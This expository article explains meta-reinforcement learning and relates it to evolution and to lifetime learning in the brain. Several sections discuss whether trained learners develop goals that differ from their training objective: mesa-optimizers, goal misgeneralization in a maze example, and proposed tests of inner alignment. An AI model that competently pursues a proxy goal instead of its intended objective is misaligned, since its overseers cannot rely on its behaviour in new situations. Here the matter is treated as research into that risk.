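# Meta-reinforcement learning as a two-level model of evolution and lifetime learning

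## Two levels of learning and the question about goals

Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) is a branch of machine learning in which researchers use reward to train a system on many tasks so that it learns each new task quickly. A slow process, called the outer loop, gradually changes the system over thousands of tasks. The inner loop is the trained system's faster adaptation within a single task. In a form of meta-RL called RL-squared, the system is a recurrent neural network that adapts to a new task only through changes in its internal activity, while its weights stay fixed.

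Animals also depend on a slow process, natural selection over many generations, and a fast one, learning within a single lifetime. Some researchers therefore use meta-RL as a small working model of evolution. *Evolving Reservoirs for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Léger, Hamon and colleagues, 2023) uses the outer loop to represent evolution and the inner loop to represent an individual's development. The comparison is also relevant to people who worry about the goals of trained systems. Human brains evolved through selection for reproductive success, yet many humans use contraception. A model with the same two levels might show whether a learner selected by one standard still pursues that standard when its environment changes.

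### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is trial-and-error learning from a number that measures success. Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, uses the example of a bird looking for food. At each moment the bird is in some state (the field where it has landed, say), takes an action, and receives a reward, here the worms it finds. Its policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability that it takes action a in state s. The environment determines which state and which reward come next. The return is the total reward over a stretch of time, usually with later rewards counting for less:

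R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Jensen interprets it in three ways: as a real preference for early reward, as a chance of 1 − γ that the situation ends or changes at each step, or as a mere device for making learning less noisy.

A reinforcement-learning algorithm looks for a policy with a high expected return. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio et al., 2023) defines such an algorithm broadly as a function that takes the record of an agent's experience and outputs a policy. Programmers usually write this function by hand, but in meta-RL, training produces all or part of it.

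The phrase "RL agent" can mean an agent that was trained by reward or an agent that tries to get as much reward as it can. Readers of *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*, a post in which the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed a set of tests, argued over this usage, and one suggested "RL-trained agent" for the first meaning and "reward-maximizer" for the second. Training by reward produces an RL-trained agent by definition, but whether that agent is also a reward-maximizer is an empirical question.

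Any learner of this kind has to balance exploration against exploitation. The bird can go back to the field that had many worms yesterday (exploitation) or try one it has never visited (exploration). A learner that explores too little can miss better options. In one of Jensen's simulations, an agent moved about a grid with two goals, worth 20 and 50 points. Agents that always took the action they currently rated best could get stuck with the smaller goal, and taking some random actions made them more likely to find the larger one.

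The bandit problem isolates this balance. A player faces a row of slot-machine arms, each of which pays out one unit with a fixed but unknown probability, and tries to win as much as possible in a set number of pulls. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) simulated many such problems with ten arms and 500 pulls, drawing each arm's probability at random between 0 and 1. Pulling arms at random earned 249 units on average. Always choosing the arm with the best record so far earned 395. An approximation to the Gittins index, a rule that also gives credit to arms the player still knows little about, earned about 438. A player who knew the best arm from the start would have averaged about 455, since the best of ten such probabilities averages 10/11. Regret is the shortfall from that ideal total.

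How much exploration a player needs depends on which bandits it is likely to meet. *Learning to Reinforcement Learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) used two-armed bandits whose reward probabilities always add up to one in several experiments. Every pull of the left arm then also gives information about the right arm, and a player who knows this can settle on one arm early. The same player would do badly on bandits with unrelated arms, because it would treat a run of losses on the left as evidence that the right arm is good. The task distribution is the collection of tasks from which an experimenter draws the training tasks, together with their probabilities. A learner trained on one distribution can carry its regularities over to other tasks as assumptions.

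### Weights and activations

A neural network consists of simple units, each of which computes a number, its activation, from the numbers that reach it. The weights are the strengths of the connections between units. In a plain feedforward network the activations depend only on the current input, so as long as the weights stay the same, the same input always leads to the same output. A recurrent network also feeds its previous activations back in:

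hₜ = f(W, hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Here hₜ is all the activations at step t, xₜ is the new input, W is the weights, and f is a fixed rule for combining them. Because hₜ depends on hₜ₋₁, which depends on hₜ₋₂, and so on, the activations can hold a trace of every input since the start. Two networks with identical weights will therefore act differently if they have had different experiences.

The agent can store what it learns in its weights, W, or its activations, h. Training changes W, typically by making actions more probable when they brought more reward than the current estimate and less probable when they brought less. Experience within a task changes only h. Jensen shows the difference with a recurrent network trained on two-armed bandits, each with new payout probabilities. The network received its last action, the last reward and the time as inputs, and its weights stayed fixed while it played each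 bandit. Even so, it tried both arms and then settled on the better one, taking longer when the two were nearly equal. Its activations started from the same point every time and moved to different regions depending on how well the arms paid. The network stored what it learned about each bandit in its activations, using a learning procedure stored in its weights.

The task period is the stretch of interaction with one task during which the network keeps its memory. Different authors call it an episode, a trial or a lifetime. When it ends, the experimenter resets the activations and a new task begins. The trained network is an in-context learner in the sense that it runs the inner loop.

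### Fitness and the argument from evolution

Natural selection requires individuals that differ, offspring that inherit the differences, and some effect of the differences on how many offspring survive to reproduce. Gene variants whose carriers leave more descendants then become more common. Fitness is the kind of reproductive success that selection favors. It includes copies of genes in relatives, because a variant can spread when its carriers help their kin. William Hamilton added this to the theory in his 1964 analysis of inclusive fitness. Fitness depends on the variant's share of the population, not on the total amount of DNA. *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, an online essay, points out that an animal could duplicate its genome a few extra times per cell with almost no extra resources, but that this would lower its fitness. Selection also doesn't involve any wish. Biologists have made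 good progress by modelling DNA as if it wanted things, as *biomimetic alignment* recounts, but fitness is a score that an observer can calculate, and organisms don't need to know about it.

In its simplest form, the argument from evolution is that selection favoured fitness but produced humans who want other things, such as good food, sex and company, so a system that engineers train on some quantity may also come to want something else. According to *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, people put so much weight on this single example because it is the only case we have of a process creating general intelligence.

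The argument depends on how wants diverged from fitness. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, illustrates this with food. A liking for sweet and fatty things led our ancestors to eat well from the food available. People later invented fast food and biscuits, and the same liking now leads many of them to eat badly. The liking was a proxy that went with fitness while selection was at work but could diverge from it afterwards. Nobody could have detected the difference between the liking and fitness by watching how our ancestors ate.

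Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) state the argument more carefully in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They note that most organisms are not trying to achieve anything. A plant, for example, carries out routines that selection has already filtered. Human brains also search for ways to reach goals, which allows behaviour that selection has never filtered, and gene frequency is not among those goals. In a footnote, they add that they do not expect the comparison to survive intense scrutiny and offer it as "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof.

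The two labels support different conclusions. An existence proof needs only one case. If the human case is sound, it establishes that strong selection for a quantity does not guarantee a product that aims at it, but not how often this happens. A forecast about trained systems also requires that training resemble natural selection in the respects that matter, and most of the criticism targets this assumption. *selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* argues that training a model for a particular task is more like a breeder's work than like raw natural selection. (Gradient descent is the standard method of changing weights in small steps that improve a score.) *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* disputes a related claim, that a fast learner inside a trained system would outpace its slow training just as human civilization outpaced genetic change. It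 argues that the human leap had causes peculiar to evolution. *unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects more bluntly that Yudkowsky and Soares's case has no basis in evidence. These disputes are hard to settle by refining the analogy, because human evolution happened once and nobody can rerun it under different conditions.

### Why meta-reinforcement learning looks like a test

Meta-RL has the parts that the argument requires, at a scale small enough to run on a computer. A slow process with a known target produces a fast learner. In RL-squared, the experimenter specifies this target, the outer objective, as total reward over a task period. Wang and colleagues stress that the learned procedure can differ starkly from the algorithm that trained the weights, both in how fast it updates and in how it explores. The outer loop can resemble evolution even more closely. *Introducing Symmetries to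 Black Box Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes one that uses an evolution strategy, which tries random variations of the weights and moves towards those with the highest lifetime reward.

Gwern Branwen's essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* treats this arrangement as very general. A slow but accurate outer standard, such as death, bankruptcy or reproductive fitness, trains and corrects a fast inner process that may be misguided. Experimenters can remove this correction by freezing the weights, and whatever tendencies the fast learner has then become visible.

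Experimenters can also change the learner's environment in ways that were never possible with humans. The simplest is to test it on tasks from outside the training distribution. Hubinger's post proposes two more. The first is to train an agent in environments where several simple objectives would explain its rewards equally well, then move it to environments where those objectives conflict. The second is to falsify the agent's reward input at test time. This input is the number the agent sees as the reward it has just received, and the test is whether the agent keeps working for the original reward or switches to the displayed one.

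The network in RL-squared already receives reward as an input. When Wang and colleagues removed that input, their network fell to chance on every bandit task. This makes the results of Hubinger's test hard to interpret, because in a bandit the displayed reward is also the learner's only evidence about which arm is good. A network that follows a false display may be pursuing the display itself, or it may be pursuing real payouts and have been misled by the display.

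How much any such experiment can say about evolution, or about learned goals in general, depends on the answers to three questions.

*Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) maps the outer loop onto evolution and the inner loop onto learning within a life. Léger and colleagues accept that mapping but reject the usual way of building the model, because evolution cannot work by backpropagation, which traces errors back to individual weights, and a genome holds too little information to specify a brain's connections one by one. Their outer loop therefore evolves three general settings of a randomly wired network, and their inner loop trains a separate set of weights during the agent's life. *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning* (2021) cites an account by Wang with three nested loops: evolution, families of tasks,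 and single tasks. On that account, the slow training of a recurrent network might correspond to years of an animal's experience, in which case its failures would be weak evidence about humans and fitness.

The fast learner may not have an objective at all. A network could play two-armed bandits tolerably well by staying with an arm after a win and switching after a loss, and it seems strained to say that such a rule has a goal. The argument from evolution, however, is about products of selection that have aims. Hubinger and colleagues call a trained system a mesa-optimizer if it runs an optimization process with its own objective. *why almost every rl agent does learned optimization* argues that RL-squared arises under the ordinary conditions of reinforcement learning, but its author grants that this alone is no cause for alarm and is concerned only about systems that have learned to search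 or plan.

Hubinger and colleagues use a toy case to show what a learner might pursue when its tasks change. An agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red, and then enters mazes with blue doors and red objects that are not doors. It might go to the blue doors, as its trainers intended. It might consistently head for the red objects, which would be goal misgeneralization, the competent pursuit of something other than the outer objective. Or it might blunder about because its training did not prepare it for the new mazes, which would be a capability failure. Only the agent that heads for red objects resembles a person who plans meals skilfully around a taste for sugar. But both it and the agent that blunders about earn almost no reward, so an experimenter who looks only at the score cannot tell them apart.

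## How slow training produces a fast learner

In RL-squared, an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm trains an ordinary recurrent network, and the way the experimenter presents the tasks causes a learning procedure to form inside the network.

### The training loop

A task period can contain several attempts at the same task, such as repeated runs through one maze. Duan and colleagues train the network by repeating these steps:

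1. Draw a task at random from the task distribution and reset the network's activations.
2. Let the network choose an action. The environment returns a reward, a new observation and a termination flag, which is 1 if the attempt has just ended and 0 otherwise.
3. Feed the observation, the action, the reward and the flag back into the network. From these and its previous activations, the network computes new activations and a probability for each possible action.
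4. When an attempt ends, put the environment back in a starting state but leave the activations alone.
5. After a set number of attempts, end the task period and return to step 1.
6. Once enough task periods have accumulated, adjust the weights to raise the total reward per task period.

An agent that already knew its task could often act on the observation alone. This network also needs the action and the reward, which together are evidence of what each action is worth. The flag lets it distinguish a jump back to the start from an effect of its last action. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) identifies step 4 as the major difference between RL-squared and a standard agent with a recurrent network.

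The outer loop needs far more experience than the learner it produces. In the simplest experiment by Wang and colleagues, the network trained on 20,000 bandits of 100 pulls each, or two million pulls in total, and could then learn a new bandit within 100 pulls.

The outer objective is

J(W) = E_{M∼p} [ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r_{H−1} ]

Here M is a task drawn from the distribution p, W is the network's weights, and H is the number of steps in the task period, across all attempts. E also averages over randomness in the environment and in the network's choices. The best possible total reward for each task doesn't depend on the weights, so raising J is the same as lowering average regret, apart from the effect of discounting.

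The task M appears in this formula but is not an input to the network, so the network must explore to achieve a high J. A network that ignored its inputs could at best learn one sequence of actions that works fairly well across all tasks. To get more reward, the network must act differently in different tasks, and its only evidence about the current task comes from the results of its own actions. An action that yields little reward now but reveals the task can therefore raise the total. The outer loop credits that action with the later reward because the sum runs to the end of the task period. If the sum stopped at the end of each attempt, a run spent finding the way around a maze would get no credit for the quicker run that followed.

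Wang and colleagues built a bandit for which this trade is easy to calculate. It has eleven arms and lasts five pulls. One of the first ten arms pays 5 and the other nine pay 1. The eleventh pays one tenth of the winning arm's number, so a payout of 0.2 means that arm 2 pays 5. On the first pull, the eleventh arm is the worst choice, with an average payout of 0.55 against 1.4 for any other. But pulling it first and then pulling the winning arm four times yields an average total of 20.55, whereas trying the ordinary arms one by one and staying with the winner if it is found averages 11. The trained network pulled the eleventh arm first and the winning arm from then on. Thompson sampling, a standard method that chooses each arm with the estimated probability that it is the best, searched through the ordinary arms instead, even when the experimenters gave it the correct task distribution.

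The network may not learn to explore even when the objective favors exploration. By chance, it has to choose the informative arm and make use of the payout often enough for the weight updates to capture the connection. Wang and colleagues made this easier by giving each possible reward its own input, rather than presenting the reward as a single number.

The form of the objective also affects how the network explores. Beck and colleagues describe a variant that leaves the first few attempts out of the sum of rewards, so a network trained this way can take risks in those attempts without penalty. The RL-squared objective counts reward from the first step, so the network has to weigh what it might learn against the reward it gives up.

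### A worked example with two arms

In some tasks, an agent can explore without giving up any reward. Suppose a coin flip decides which arm of a two-armed bandit gives a reward with probability 0.75 and which with probability 0.25. Wang and colleagues used this bandit as their "medium" difficulty level, and it is simple enough to work out the best strategy by hand.

Let the odds be the probability that the left arm is the good one divided by the probability that the right arm is. They start at 1. A win on the left is three times as likely if the left arm is good (0.75 against 0.25), so it multiplies the odds by 3. A loss on the left multiplies them by 1/3. On the right the effects are reversed, because a win there is evidence against the left arm and a loss is evidence for it. After any number of pulls,

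odds = 3ᵏ, where k = (left wins + right losses) − (left losses + right wins)

After a player wins on the left, the odds that the left arm is good are 3, a probability of 0.75. A loss on the left returns the odds to 1, and another lowers them to 1/3. The player switches to the right, and if that pull wins, the odds fall to 1/9. The right arm is now the good one with probability 0.9, and the next pull on it wins with probability 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70.

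The best policy is always to pull the arm that is currently more likely to be good, because both arms are equally informative. Whichever arm the player pulls, k moves toward the correct answer with probability 0.75 and away from it with probability 0.25, so the choice affects only the immediate reward. Usually this policy would be too greedy, since the other arm might be more informative. With two unrelated arms, for example, the argument would fail because a pull on one would reveal nothing about the other.

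The same reasoning gives the best possible score. A walk that steps the right way three times out of four spends an average of one step on the wrong side of zero and two steps at zero, where the player has to guess. The player therefore makes two wrong pulls on average, and each lowers the expected score by half a unit. Over 100 pulls, the best player averages about 74 units, one less than someone who knew the good arm from the start. A player who stays after a win and switches after a loss averages about 62, and one who pulls at random averages 50.

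The training loop doesn't contain the odds or the rule for updating them. But no policy gets more reward on average over this task distribution than the one that follows k, so a network that maximized J for 100 undiscounted pulls would have to make the same choices, except when k is zero and either arm will do. Its activations would need to carry only one number, in some form. More generally, Beck and colleagues treat meta-RL as a decision problem in which the task's identity is hidden. The best policy then depends either on the full history of the task period or on a summary that keeps everything relevant, such as the probability of each task given the evidence so far. In the two-arm case, k is such a summary.

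A policy is Bayes-optimal if it earns the highest possible average reward given the task distribution and the evidence so far. Hoppmann and Scholz report that RL-squared was Bayes-optimal in experiments on simple benchmarks such as bandits. They add that the experimenters had constructed those task distributions so that the optimum could be calculated, and that the result does not guarantee optimality on broader distributions.

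### The experiments of 2016

The first papers tested RL-squared mainly on small problems, where good hand-designed methods already existed. The table shows total rewards reported by Duan and colleagues, each averaged over 1,000 new bandits of the kind used in training. UCB1, one of the hand-designed methods, adds a bonus to the estimated value of arms it has seldom tried.

| Arms | Pulls | Greedy | Thompson sampling | UCB1 | Gittins index (approx.) | RL-squared |
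|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 6.6 | 5.5 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 100 | 77.1 | 76.7 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 | 100 | 78.0 | 64.5 | 84.3 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| 10 | 500 | 395.0 | 429.5 | 437.1 | 437.8 | 432.5 |
| 50 | 500 | 402.8 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

With 10 arms and 100 pulls, the trained network slightly outscored the approximate Gittins index, 83.5 to 82.8. Researchers designed most of the standard methods to do well in the long run, whereas the outer loop trained the network for exactly 100 pulls, which left some room for improvement. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the network fell well behind, scoring 438.9 to the index's 463.7.

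Duan and colleagues then tested whether the network's design was limiting its performance. They trained a network of the same design to reproduce the Gittins method's choices in recorded games. On new bandits this network did as well as the Gittins method, so the outer loop had failed to find weights that would have given the original network the same performance.

Weak optimization may not fully explain the shortfall. The bandit training used a discount factor of 0.99, under which a reward 400 pulls ahead counts for less than 2 percent of an immediate one, while the table counts all rewards equally. The outer loop was therefore optimizing a slightly different quantity from the one in the table. Either way, the shortfall came from the slow process and is not evidence that the fast learner had a different objective.

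A similar pattern appeared in randomly generated problems with ten states and five actions, where an action affects the next state as well as the reward. With 10 attempts per task, RL-squared averaged 156.2 and the best hand-designed method averaged 150.2. With 100 attempts, RL-squared averaged 1,913.7 and the best hand-designed method averaged 1,973.9. Duan and colleagues think the network did well with few attempts because it stopped exploring sooner. Ten attempts are too few to estimate the whole problem, so a method that keeps trying to estimate it loses reward.

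Another network was trained to find a target in small mazes from images alone, with two attempts per maze. On new mazes, its successful attempts averaged 52.4 steps the first time and 39.1 the second, so it was using what it had found. It sometimes forgot where the target was and searched again. Results also varied greatly with the random starting weights, and the published maze scores come from the best training run.

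Wang and colleagues also reported only their best networks for bandits with unrelated arms. They trained networks under 100 randomly chosen settings and averaged the results of the top five, though they picked those five on one set of bandits and scored them on another. These networks had lower regret than UCB and Thompson sampling but higher regret than the Gittins index. The 2016 results therefore show that this kind of training can produce a competent fast learner, but give little evidence of how reliably it does so.

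When Wang and colleagues ran a control without the reward input, play fell to chance. The outer loop still received every reward, but this didn't help because each arm is equally likely to be the good one in a new bandit, so no weights can favor the right arm in advance.

The other finding is that the network adjusted its own rate of learning. Wang and colleagues trained it on two-armed bandits whose payout probabilities changed during the task period, quickly in some periods and slowly in others. Only the run of wins and losses indicated which. When probabilities change fast, old results soon become irrelevant, so a good player gives more weight to recent ones. To see whether the network did this, they fitted its choices with the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a standard model of animal learning that moves an estimated value V toward each new reward r:

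V ← V + α(r − V)

The learning rate α determines how far the estimate moves. The α that best fit the network's choices was higher in fast-changing periods than in slow ones. Wang and colleagues ran the same analysis on an artificial player with a fixed α of 0.5 and recovered a constant rate, so the fitting method was not producing the effect. The network also had lower regret than that player, although 0.5 was the best fixed rate for these bandits. The network adjusted its rate through its activations, separately from the learning rate that the experimenters had set for the outer loop.

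### The Adaptive Agent

These early networks had serious limits. Hoppmann and Scholz review later comparisons in which RL-squared performed very poorly on simulated walking and on Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks. Its scores rose a little at the start of training and then hardly moved. Some successors train part of the network specifically to estimate which task it is in, while others give the network a better memory.

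The most ambitious system in the second group is DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, or AdA, described in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). Its tasks are set in a simulated 3D world, which it sees in the first person. Each task has a goal and a set of rules about objects. One rule might be that when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both vanish and a purple cube appears. The designers can hide some or all of the rules, so the agent must discover them by trying combinations. There are more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. During training, AdA gets one to six attempts at each task and keeps its memory across them. As in RL-squared, its inputs include its previous action and reward. Unlike a bandit player, it also receives a coded description of its goal, so it mostly has to learn how the world works rather than what counts as success.

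AdA replaces the plain recurrent network with a Transformer, which stores a record of many earlier steps and uses a mechanism called attention to pick out the relevant ones. With attention, the network no longer has to compress everything that has happened into a single running state. The DeepMind team also tried a plain recurrent network of the same total size, but it did not adapt to these tasks. Adding attention to it recovered most of the Transformer's performance.

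The team also changed the outer loop. Most randomly generated tasks are too easy or too hard to teach the agent anything, so the training program estimates the agent's regret on each task and prioritizes those where regret is high. For the first four billion steps, AdA also learned to match the choices of a smaller agent that the team had already trained by reward. AdA's training keeps the general idea behind the formula for J, but not its assumptions that the task distribution is fixed and that only reward shapes the learner.

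After 100 billion training steps, the agent faced 1,000 new tasks from the same distribution. Extra attempts improved its final score on more than 80 percent of them. On the first attempt, it still did as well as an agent trained only on single attempts. In one task, where combining the wrong pair of objects led to a dead end, it tried different combinations until it found one that worked, then solved the task more efficiently on later attempts.

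The team also compared AdA with people on 30 hand-made tasks. Both median scores rose with the number of attempts, and AdA's rose at least as steeply. The comparison of absolute scores is less reliable because the human players complained of lag. AdA failed a few tasks that the humans could solve. One of them required using one object as a tool to move another, which was extremely rare in training.

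Larger networks and longer memories improved the scores, especially when the agent had more attempts. Training on a pool of 25 billion tasks also gave better results than training on 200 million. The 2016 bandit experiments are therefore a poor guide to how capable an in-context learner can become, but they remain useful because researchers can calculate what the best possible learner would do.

### Learning to learn by imitation

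An outer loop can also produce an in-context learner without increasing reward at all. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, ran an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm separately on many tasks and saved the full history of each run, from early blunders to competent play. They then trained a Transformer to predict the next action in these histories by reducing the loss

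L(W) = − Σₙ Σₜ log P_W(aₜ | hₜ₋₁, oₜ)

where n indexes the histories, oₜ is the current observation, and h here stands for the preceding stretch of observations, actions and rewards. The recorded player kept improving, so a good prediction has to be slightly better play than the history it follows. A network that predicts well and then acts on its own predictions will improve too.

One test task was a dark room, a 9 × 9 grid with an invisible goal. The imitating network learned to find new goals within its context. It matched an RL-squared network trained for a billion steps in this task and in a related one with an invisible key and door, and came within 13 percent of it in a visual maze. It also needed less experience to learn than the algorithm that had supplied the histories. As a control, Laskin and colleagues trained a second network only on expert play. It mostly failed to explore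 or improve, so the imitation worked because the data contained learning and not just good play. Near-optimal results also required a context long enough to hold two to four attempts.

Researchers now often call both approaches in-context reinforcement learning. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the name for reinforcement learning that happens while the network runs, without weight updates. The sign of such learning is that performance improves as information about the task accumulates in the context. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides the training methods into supervised pretraining, which imitates existing algorithms, and reinforcement pretraining, which includes RL-squared. According to *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025), reinforcement pretraining guides the network to develop its own algorithm.

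This distinction matters for the comparison with evolution because natural selection had no finished learner to copy. An imitating network may perform as well as one trained by reward, but its outer loop increases resemblance to a teacher, so its behavior on new tasks is weaker evidence about what selection for success produces. Researchers nevertheless increasingly use imitation to build general agents. In *Vintix II*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) trained a single agent across hundreds of tasks with a method that competes with algorithm distillation, and report clear gains on held-out tasks.

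### Language models

Recent work applies the outer loop of RL-squared to large language models, which already adapt to instructions and examples in their context but often explore poorly. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave a small open model up to three attempts at each task and had it write a reflection after each failure. The attempts and reflections stayed in the context for the next attempt, so text played the role of activations in the original method.

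Their objective makes the incentive to explore explicit. An action in attempt n receives credit for the reward that follows it in the same attempt, plus a discounted share of later attempts:

Gₙ = gₙ + δgₙ₊₁ + δ²gₙ₊₂ + …

Here gₙ is the reward still to come in attempt n, and each later g is the return from a whole attempt. With δ = 0 this is ordinary reinforcement learning, and a failed attempt earns nothing. Jiang and colleagues used δ = 0.6, so the actions in a failed first attempt receive 60 percent of the return from a success on the second attempt, or 36 percent if success comes on the third. Both kinds of training used the same number of attempts per weight update. The new objective raised success rates by 11 percentage points on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, 14 on Minesweeper and 19 on a simulated shopping site. It also left the model with more varied strategies in Minesweeper than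 ordinary training did.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, tested whether such training carries over to different games. They trained models on rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack, and tested them on mazes and the code-breaking game Mastermind. They rewarded the model for the number of successes in three attempts and ignored any partial credit the games offered, so it could not earn reward without finishing the task. After training, a 14-billion-parameter model matched GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model since superseded, in average success on the two test games and did much better than a model trained on single attempts. *MAGE* (2026) reports a similar result for games against other agents, with higher win rates even against opponents not used in training.

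These experiments are weaker evidence than AdA about where fast learning comes from. The language models could learn from context before the reward training began, and they had probably read about Mastermind, though they had not played it in training. The outer loop therefore improved a fast learner that training on text had already produced. AdA and the smaller agent it first imitated were both trained from scratch, so AdA's ability to learn within a task came from training by reward.

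## The prefrontal cortex model and its biological evidence

The idea that a slow learner can train a fast one has also become a theory of how the brain learns from reward. Wang and Kurth-Nelson, who had led the bandit experiments of 2016, published the theory in 2018 with Botvinick and other co-authors. Their paper, *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, proposed that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, trains the prefrontal cortex until it can learn by itself.

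The theory starts from a puzzle. Many dopamine neurons fire in short bursts when an outcome is better than expected. Neuroscientists interpret this as a reward prediction error:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

V is the future reward the animal expects from a situation, r is the reward it has just received, and γ is the discount factor. On the standard account, this signal adjusts synapses, the connections between neurons, in a deep brain structure called the striatum, which makes actions that turned out well more likely. But the firing of prefrontal neurons also reflects recent choices, recent rewards and the current value of each option, which is roughly what a reinforcement-learning algorithm must track. The brain therefore seems to have two complete systems for reinforcement learning, one that learns by changing synapses and one that learns through changes in neural activity.

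In an earlier proposal, dopamine handled model-free learning, which simply repeats actions that have been rewarded, and the prefrontal cortex handled model-based learning, which uses knowledge of how the task works. But dopamine signals also reflect knowledge of the task, which conflicts with this division.

Wang and colleagues rest their alternative on three premises:

1. The prefrontal cortex forms a recurrent network together with the parts of the striatum and thalamus that it connects to. This network receives perceptions, the last action and the last reward, and it produces the next action and an estimate of value.
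2. Dopamine carries prediction errors, and these train the network's synapses by model-free reinforcement learning.
3. The animal faces a stream of related tasks, not a single one.

All three ideas were already in the literature. The new claim is that together they are enough to produce a second reinforcement-learning algorithm in the network's activity. This is RL-squared applied to the brain, except that both loops run within one animal's life. Dopamine drives the outer loop, and prefrontal activity carries out the inner loop.

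### Five simulated experiments

Wang and colleagues supported the theory by simulating published experiments. Most of their networks had only 48 LSTM units, a type of recurrent unit that keeps its contents from one step to the next unless it has learned to overwrite them. The weights stayed fixed in every test. The researchers aimed to reproduce qualitative patterns and did not tune the networks to match the animals' numbers. Five of the simulations concern how the trained network learns, and a sixth alters the dopamine signal.

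The first simulation used a task in which monkeys chose between two targets. A target became more likely to pay the longer the monkey ignored it:

p = 1 − (1 − p₀)ⁿ⁺¹

Here p₀ is the target's base probability and n is the number of trials for which the monkey has neglected it. After four trials of neglect, a target with a base probability of 0.1 gives a reward with probability 0.41, slightly higher than that of a target at 0.4 that the monkey has just chosen. A good strategy is therefore to favor the target with the higher base probability but keep returning to the other. The monkeys did this, and divided their choices roughly in proportion to the rewards each target yielded. The network did the same, even at base probabilities that Wang and colleagues had left out of its training. Those values lay between ranges it had trained on, so this was a mild test of generalization. Its units also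 encoded quantities that Tsutsui and colleagues had found in the monkeys' prefrontal neurons, such as the last choice, the last reward and the values of the targets.

The second simulation also concerned learning rates. Behrens and colleagues had given people a two-armed bandit task whose payout probabilities held steady for a while and then kept switching. People gave recent results more weight during the volatile periods. The 2016 network had already shown an adjustable learning rate, and the new one reproduced this human pattern. About 37 percent of its units tracked the task's volatility, similar to a signal that brain imaging had found in the human dorsal cingulate cortex.

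The learning rates that best described the network's choices were orders of magnitude larger than 0.00005, the rate used to update its weights in this simulation. Wang and colleagues cite this gap as evidence that the inner algorithm differs from the one that trained the network. But the size of the gap means little, because the fitted rates are the fraction of a prediction error added to an estimate of value, while the weight-update rate scales small changes to thousands of weights. The network's ability to learn with frozen weights is better evidence of a separate process. Its ability to adjust its learning rate also depended on training with shifting volatility, which stood in for prior experience that the human players were assumed to have but that nobody had measured.

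The third experiment concerned dopamine signals that reflect knowledge of a task. A monkey looked at a target that appeared on the left or the right. Only one side was rewarded at a time, and the rewarded side occasionally switched. After the monkey discovered the change on one side, its dopamine neurons immediately responded differently to the other side, where it had not yet experienced the change. A learner that only averages past rewards for each target would have to try the other side before its response to that side changed.

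The network's prediction errors changed in the same way, and the formula for δ explains why. When a target appears, no reward has arrived yet, so δ depends on the difference between two values that the recurrent network supplies. Training had made the network's activity represent which side was currently rewarded. One surprising result switched that representation and, with it, the values of both targets. However, the monkeys' dopamine response was weaker for the inferred change than for the experienced one, and the model did not show this difference. In the same task, recordings from another brain area, the lateral habenula, fit the model better.

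### The two-step task

The fourth simulation used a task that psychologists designed to separate model-free from model-based learning. Each trial starts with a choice between two actions, A1 and A2. A1 leads to state S1 with probability 0.8 and to S2 with probability 0.2, and A2 reverses these probabilities. One state gives a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. Each trial has a 2.5 percent chance of a random redraw of which state is more likely to give a reward.

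Suppose a player chooses A1, reaches S2 by the less likely transition, and gets a reward. A model-free learner becomes more likely to repeat A1 because that action was followed by a reward. A model-based learner concludes that S2 is probably the good state and switches to A2, which usually leads there. If S2 is the good state, A2 leads to a reward with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, compared with 0.26 for A1.

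Wang and colleagues trained their network on 10,000 task periods of 100 trials each. With its weights frozen, its choices showed the same model-based pattern as those of rats in this task. The prediction errors of a model-based planner explained 89 percent of the variance in the network's prediction errors. The part of the model-free predictions that differed from the planner's explained essentially none. The outer loop, which was entirely model-free, had therefore produced a model-based learner.

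Two details limit this result. People in the original brain-imaging study mixed model-free and model-based behaviour, while the network was purely model-based. Wang and colleagues leave open how to interpret the evidence that brains contain both. The transition probabilities also stayed the same throughout training, so the weights could store them, and within a task period the network had to work out only which state was currently good. A learned rule that a reward in S2 favours A2, whichever action preceded it, would produce the same pattern without searching through possible futures.

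### Harlow's monkeys

The third and fourth simulations each alternated between two versions of a task, so a network could become familiar with both. The fifth was based on a classic experiment that kept introducing new objects. In the 1940s the psychologist Harry Harlow showed a monkey two unfamiliar objects, one of which covered a well containing food. The monkey picked one, the experimenter shuffled their positions, and the same object hid the food again. After six trials, the experimenter replaced both objects with new ones. At first the monkeys took several trials to settle on the right object, but after much practice they needed only one, an improvement Harlow called "learning to learn". If the first object they tried had food, they stayed with it, and otherwise they switched.

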